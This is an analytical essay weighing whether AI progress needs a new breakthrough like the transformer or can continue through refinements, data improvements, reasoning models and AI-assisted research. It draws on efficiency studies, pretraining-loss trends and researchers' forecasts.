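In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of past models and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the current rate of progress, which all imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. These figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

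Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in efficiency to many small changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by undoing such changes one at a time in a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes had improved efficiency less than twofold. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. With all the tested changes, the small transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

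The gains were much larger in bigger networks. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to 29-fold in the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it had reached 352-fold at 2023 computing budgets.

The second-largest gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra computing power between a larger network and more data. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power would make the network about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the developer should instead increase both tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, and everything else they counted a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied by the transformer's gain, these give a total of roughly 3,400-fold,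 of which the transformer accounts for 72% on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, a single conceptual breakthrough, the transformer in 2017, produced most of the measured gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues infer that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs, which supports the sceptics. But the transformer's lead kept growing for years simply because developers gave it more computing power, so one idea can support progress for a long time.

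This also means that measured progress depends heavily on which older model is used for comparison. A series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that measure its algorithms don't improve.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But they relied on historical models, and newer models usually had both better algorithms and more computing power, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could vary algorithms and computing power independently.

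Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small networks using every combination of seven training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the improvement in recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were selecting pages from the whole web, using programs trained to predict which ones would help a model most.

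All the recipes used transformers, so this comparison leaves out the large earlier gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also doubt that the result applies fully to leading models, which are large enough to learn from mediocre text too. They think the main value of better recipes may have been to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't measure.

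Choosing better text is a refinement, and the supply of text limits it. Most of the collections were selected from the same web archive, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. After that, developers will depend more on data that models produce through practice, simulation or search. AlphaZero learned this way, but it could use the rules of the game to determine who had won.

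### Where reasoning models belong

These studies leave out the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning models that began with o1 in 2024. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

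Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also need more computation to answer each question. By that estimate, the change brought a larger gain than all the small refinements in their reconstruction combined, but a much smaller one than the transformer.

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between 2023 and late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, predicted text about equally well. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. So the sceptics were right that pretraining alone, as OpenAI was then doing it, would not have been enough.

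The improvement is hard to attribute to any one idea. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing time per question and had them write out their reasoning. Progress sped up around then on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restrictive conditions, so the gains may be partly specific to the kind of work developers trained them on.

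François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, had argued for years that making language models larger would not teach them to solve unfamiliar problems. When o3 did well on his original puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same results from GPT-4. He may be right about GPT-4, but the main parts of o3's method were already known, so by the definition used here the reasoning models were a refinement, though one with an unusually large effect.

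If the next obstacle requires another new combination of known techniques, ordinary research on present methods might overcome it. So the sceptics need to show that it requires an advance more like the transformer.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Developers track it with the pretraining loss:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text)

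*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's code that was kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor.

According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began solving a series of long-standing mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and a model at 0.76 gave it about 47%. Models became far more capable as their predictions improved slightly.

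*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Normally, each further improvement costs more than the last. Loss tends to follow a scaling law of the form

loss = *L* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

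where *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, and *A* and *b* are constants. Gundlach and colleagues found *b* to be about 0.093 for their small transformers. At that value, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing power, or more than five years of growth at four times a year. Steady growth in computing power should therefore have made the fall in loss slow down. The acceleration suggests a sudden increase in computing power, better methods or data, or a problem with the measurement.

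On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that appeared around the start of the acceleration as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration needed no new principle and probably won't last.

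The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, which can alter the loss without changing ability, but that was long before 2026.

Other measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use the extra text they write while reasoning. A model that predicts much better may then gain less than expected on tests that allow long answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that the loss of Anthropic's models has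 also fallen over time, but points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's record in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence that pretraining has not reached a limit. This claim is easier to defend than any explanation of why the loss fell so fast, and it is enough to undermine the prediction that pretraining was about to stop improving.

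Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). It reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. If the company's explanation is right, it beat the trend mainly by putting more resources into methods it already had.

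But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Companies can also describe the same work in different ways, and work described as organisational investment might include an important discovery by researchers.

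Either a secret new principle or a much larger training run could produce a curve like OpenAI's. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much computing power and what data went into each model. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models score similarly, which is weak evidence that neither company has a decisive secret. If one did, the other would have needed to find something equally valuable to match its scores.

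### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The November 2026 AI100 report, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, also raised concerns about limits to scaling.

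The survey is the clearest evidence of what researchers in the field thought, but it came before most of the results in mathematics and forecasting. Its question was also about scaling up, which would not normally include improving training methods, so someone could agree with the majority and still believe that refinements will be enough.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Events in 2026 partly support his prediction, if gw is right that OpenAI was applying two years of accumulated research. But DeepMind's account of Argon suggests that scaling still works too.

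Chollet co-founded the company Ndea in January 2025 to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that solves a problem. He thinks such programs would let a system learn from a few examples, as people do. Ramez Naam instead questions whether progress has been as fast as it appears. He compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with companies' records of their own work, and the results suggest that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what models can do.

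Hassabis said in January 2026 that one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary, and in October he shortened his timeline for general intelligence. These views are compatible, because he may expect the breakthroughs to come sooner. A forecast of when AI will reach some level is therefore poor evidence of whether the forecaster thinks a new idea is needed to get there.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a fairly broad consensus that today's training methods are not enough to reach even human-level general intelligence. But they regard most of the proposed remedies, such as longer memory and learning on the job, as extensions of present methods. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely new type of network or training method.

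Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. In principle, an ideal agent could predict the consequences of its actions in any computable world and choose the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run this agent exactly, but a large predictive model with a planning procedure roughly approximates it. They identify no fundamental barrier to improving the approximation, though they call the theoretical case incomplete. We also can't tell from the argument how much computing power a useful approximation would take.

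Several of the obstacles they list have little to do with new ideas. Developers could run out of data, money, chips or electricity, or governments could slow them down. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. People may also be unable to score the work of a system that has surpassed them, which would leave developers without a reliable reward for training.

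The obstacle closest to the sceptics' case is the "abstraction barrier". Their colleague Alexander Lerchner hypothesises that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. They doubt that a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton could reach general relativity.

That seems likely, but no individual in Newton's time could have done it either, because it took more than two centuries of mathematics and experiments by many people. A fairer comparison would give the model instruments, time and colleagues. Lerchner's hypothesis also matters much more in theoretical physics than in Go or in proving theorems that somebody has already stated.

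Most of these views are about general intelligence, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do in a single field. The AAAI majority could be right and AI could still surpass every number theorist, because finding proofs that a computer can check may not require a new way of learning, even if running a company for ten years does.

### Many copies of one expert

Even if no single model became better than the best human, many copies working together might. Developers can copy a model with everything it has learned, and the copies can exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. They think it would be hard to deny that millions of fast human-level systems were superintelligent as a group. They define superintelligence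 roughly as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

The value of extra copies of a model depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If their failures are independent, enough copies will probably solve a problem that each one rarely solves, provided the group can recognise the right answer. But 500 copies that all lack the same concept will probably fail just as one does.

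Human groups benefit from people with different training. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model with different instructions can get the same benefit. In Metaculus's forecasting contests, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, so a larger group is not necessarily better.

A group of copies of an AI that beat the best individual human would be superhuman as defined here, because present methods include running several agents. Beating a whole field is a harder test. On a famous open problem, a group of copies is already competing with everyone who has tried to solve it, but in most other work nobody has set up such a comparison.

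### If AI supplies the next idea

AI could also find the missing breakthrough itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can help improve AI: better code and designs, better data, and better division of labour between agents. Better data and division of labour would mostly strengthen present methods, while a new design could introduce a new principle of learning. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to fundamental research on pretraining, and thinks many advances could come in quick succession as early as 2027.

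The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is fairly good, but the size of the effect is disputed. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson interprets a November report by METR as showing that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is less than half once we count the extra computing power that Anthropic would have used for experiments. The argument uses a simple model:

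progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI makes research labour four times as productive, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples the computing power for experiments, progress is four times as fast, and AI labour directly accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour has to be the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's increase could come from the same change in training, made later.

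AI could also speed up some research enormously without finding a new principle. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could have made many of the past improvements in data just by trying options and measuring the results.

A breakthrough may be harder to find by experiment because its benefits can be too small to notice at small scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks was modest in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments and grew with computing power. An AI that did research by running thousands of small tests and keeping only the clear winners might discard the next idea of this kind. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson thinks this problem probably only slightly weakens the case for AI rapidly improving itself without more computing power, because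 companies are likely to measure their algorithms' progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much.

Suppose a model built with current methods invents a new principle of learning, and a system trained on that principle then surpasses the best experts in medicine. The sceptics would be right that this took a conceptual breakthrough, but the need for one would no longer be a reason to expect a long delay, because AI could make the breakthrough without waiting for a human to think of it. The timing would then depend largely on how good AI is at inventing learning methods, and the agents Epoch AI tested in October were still far behind people at that.
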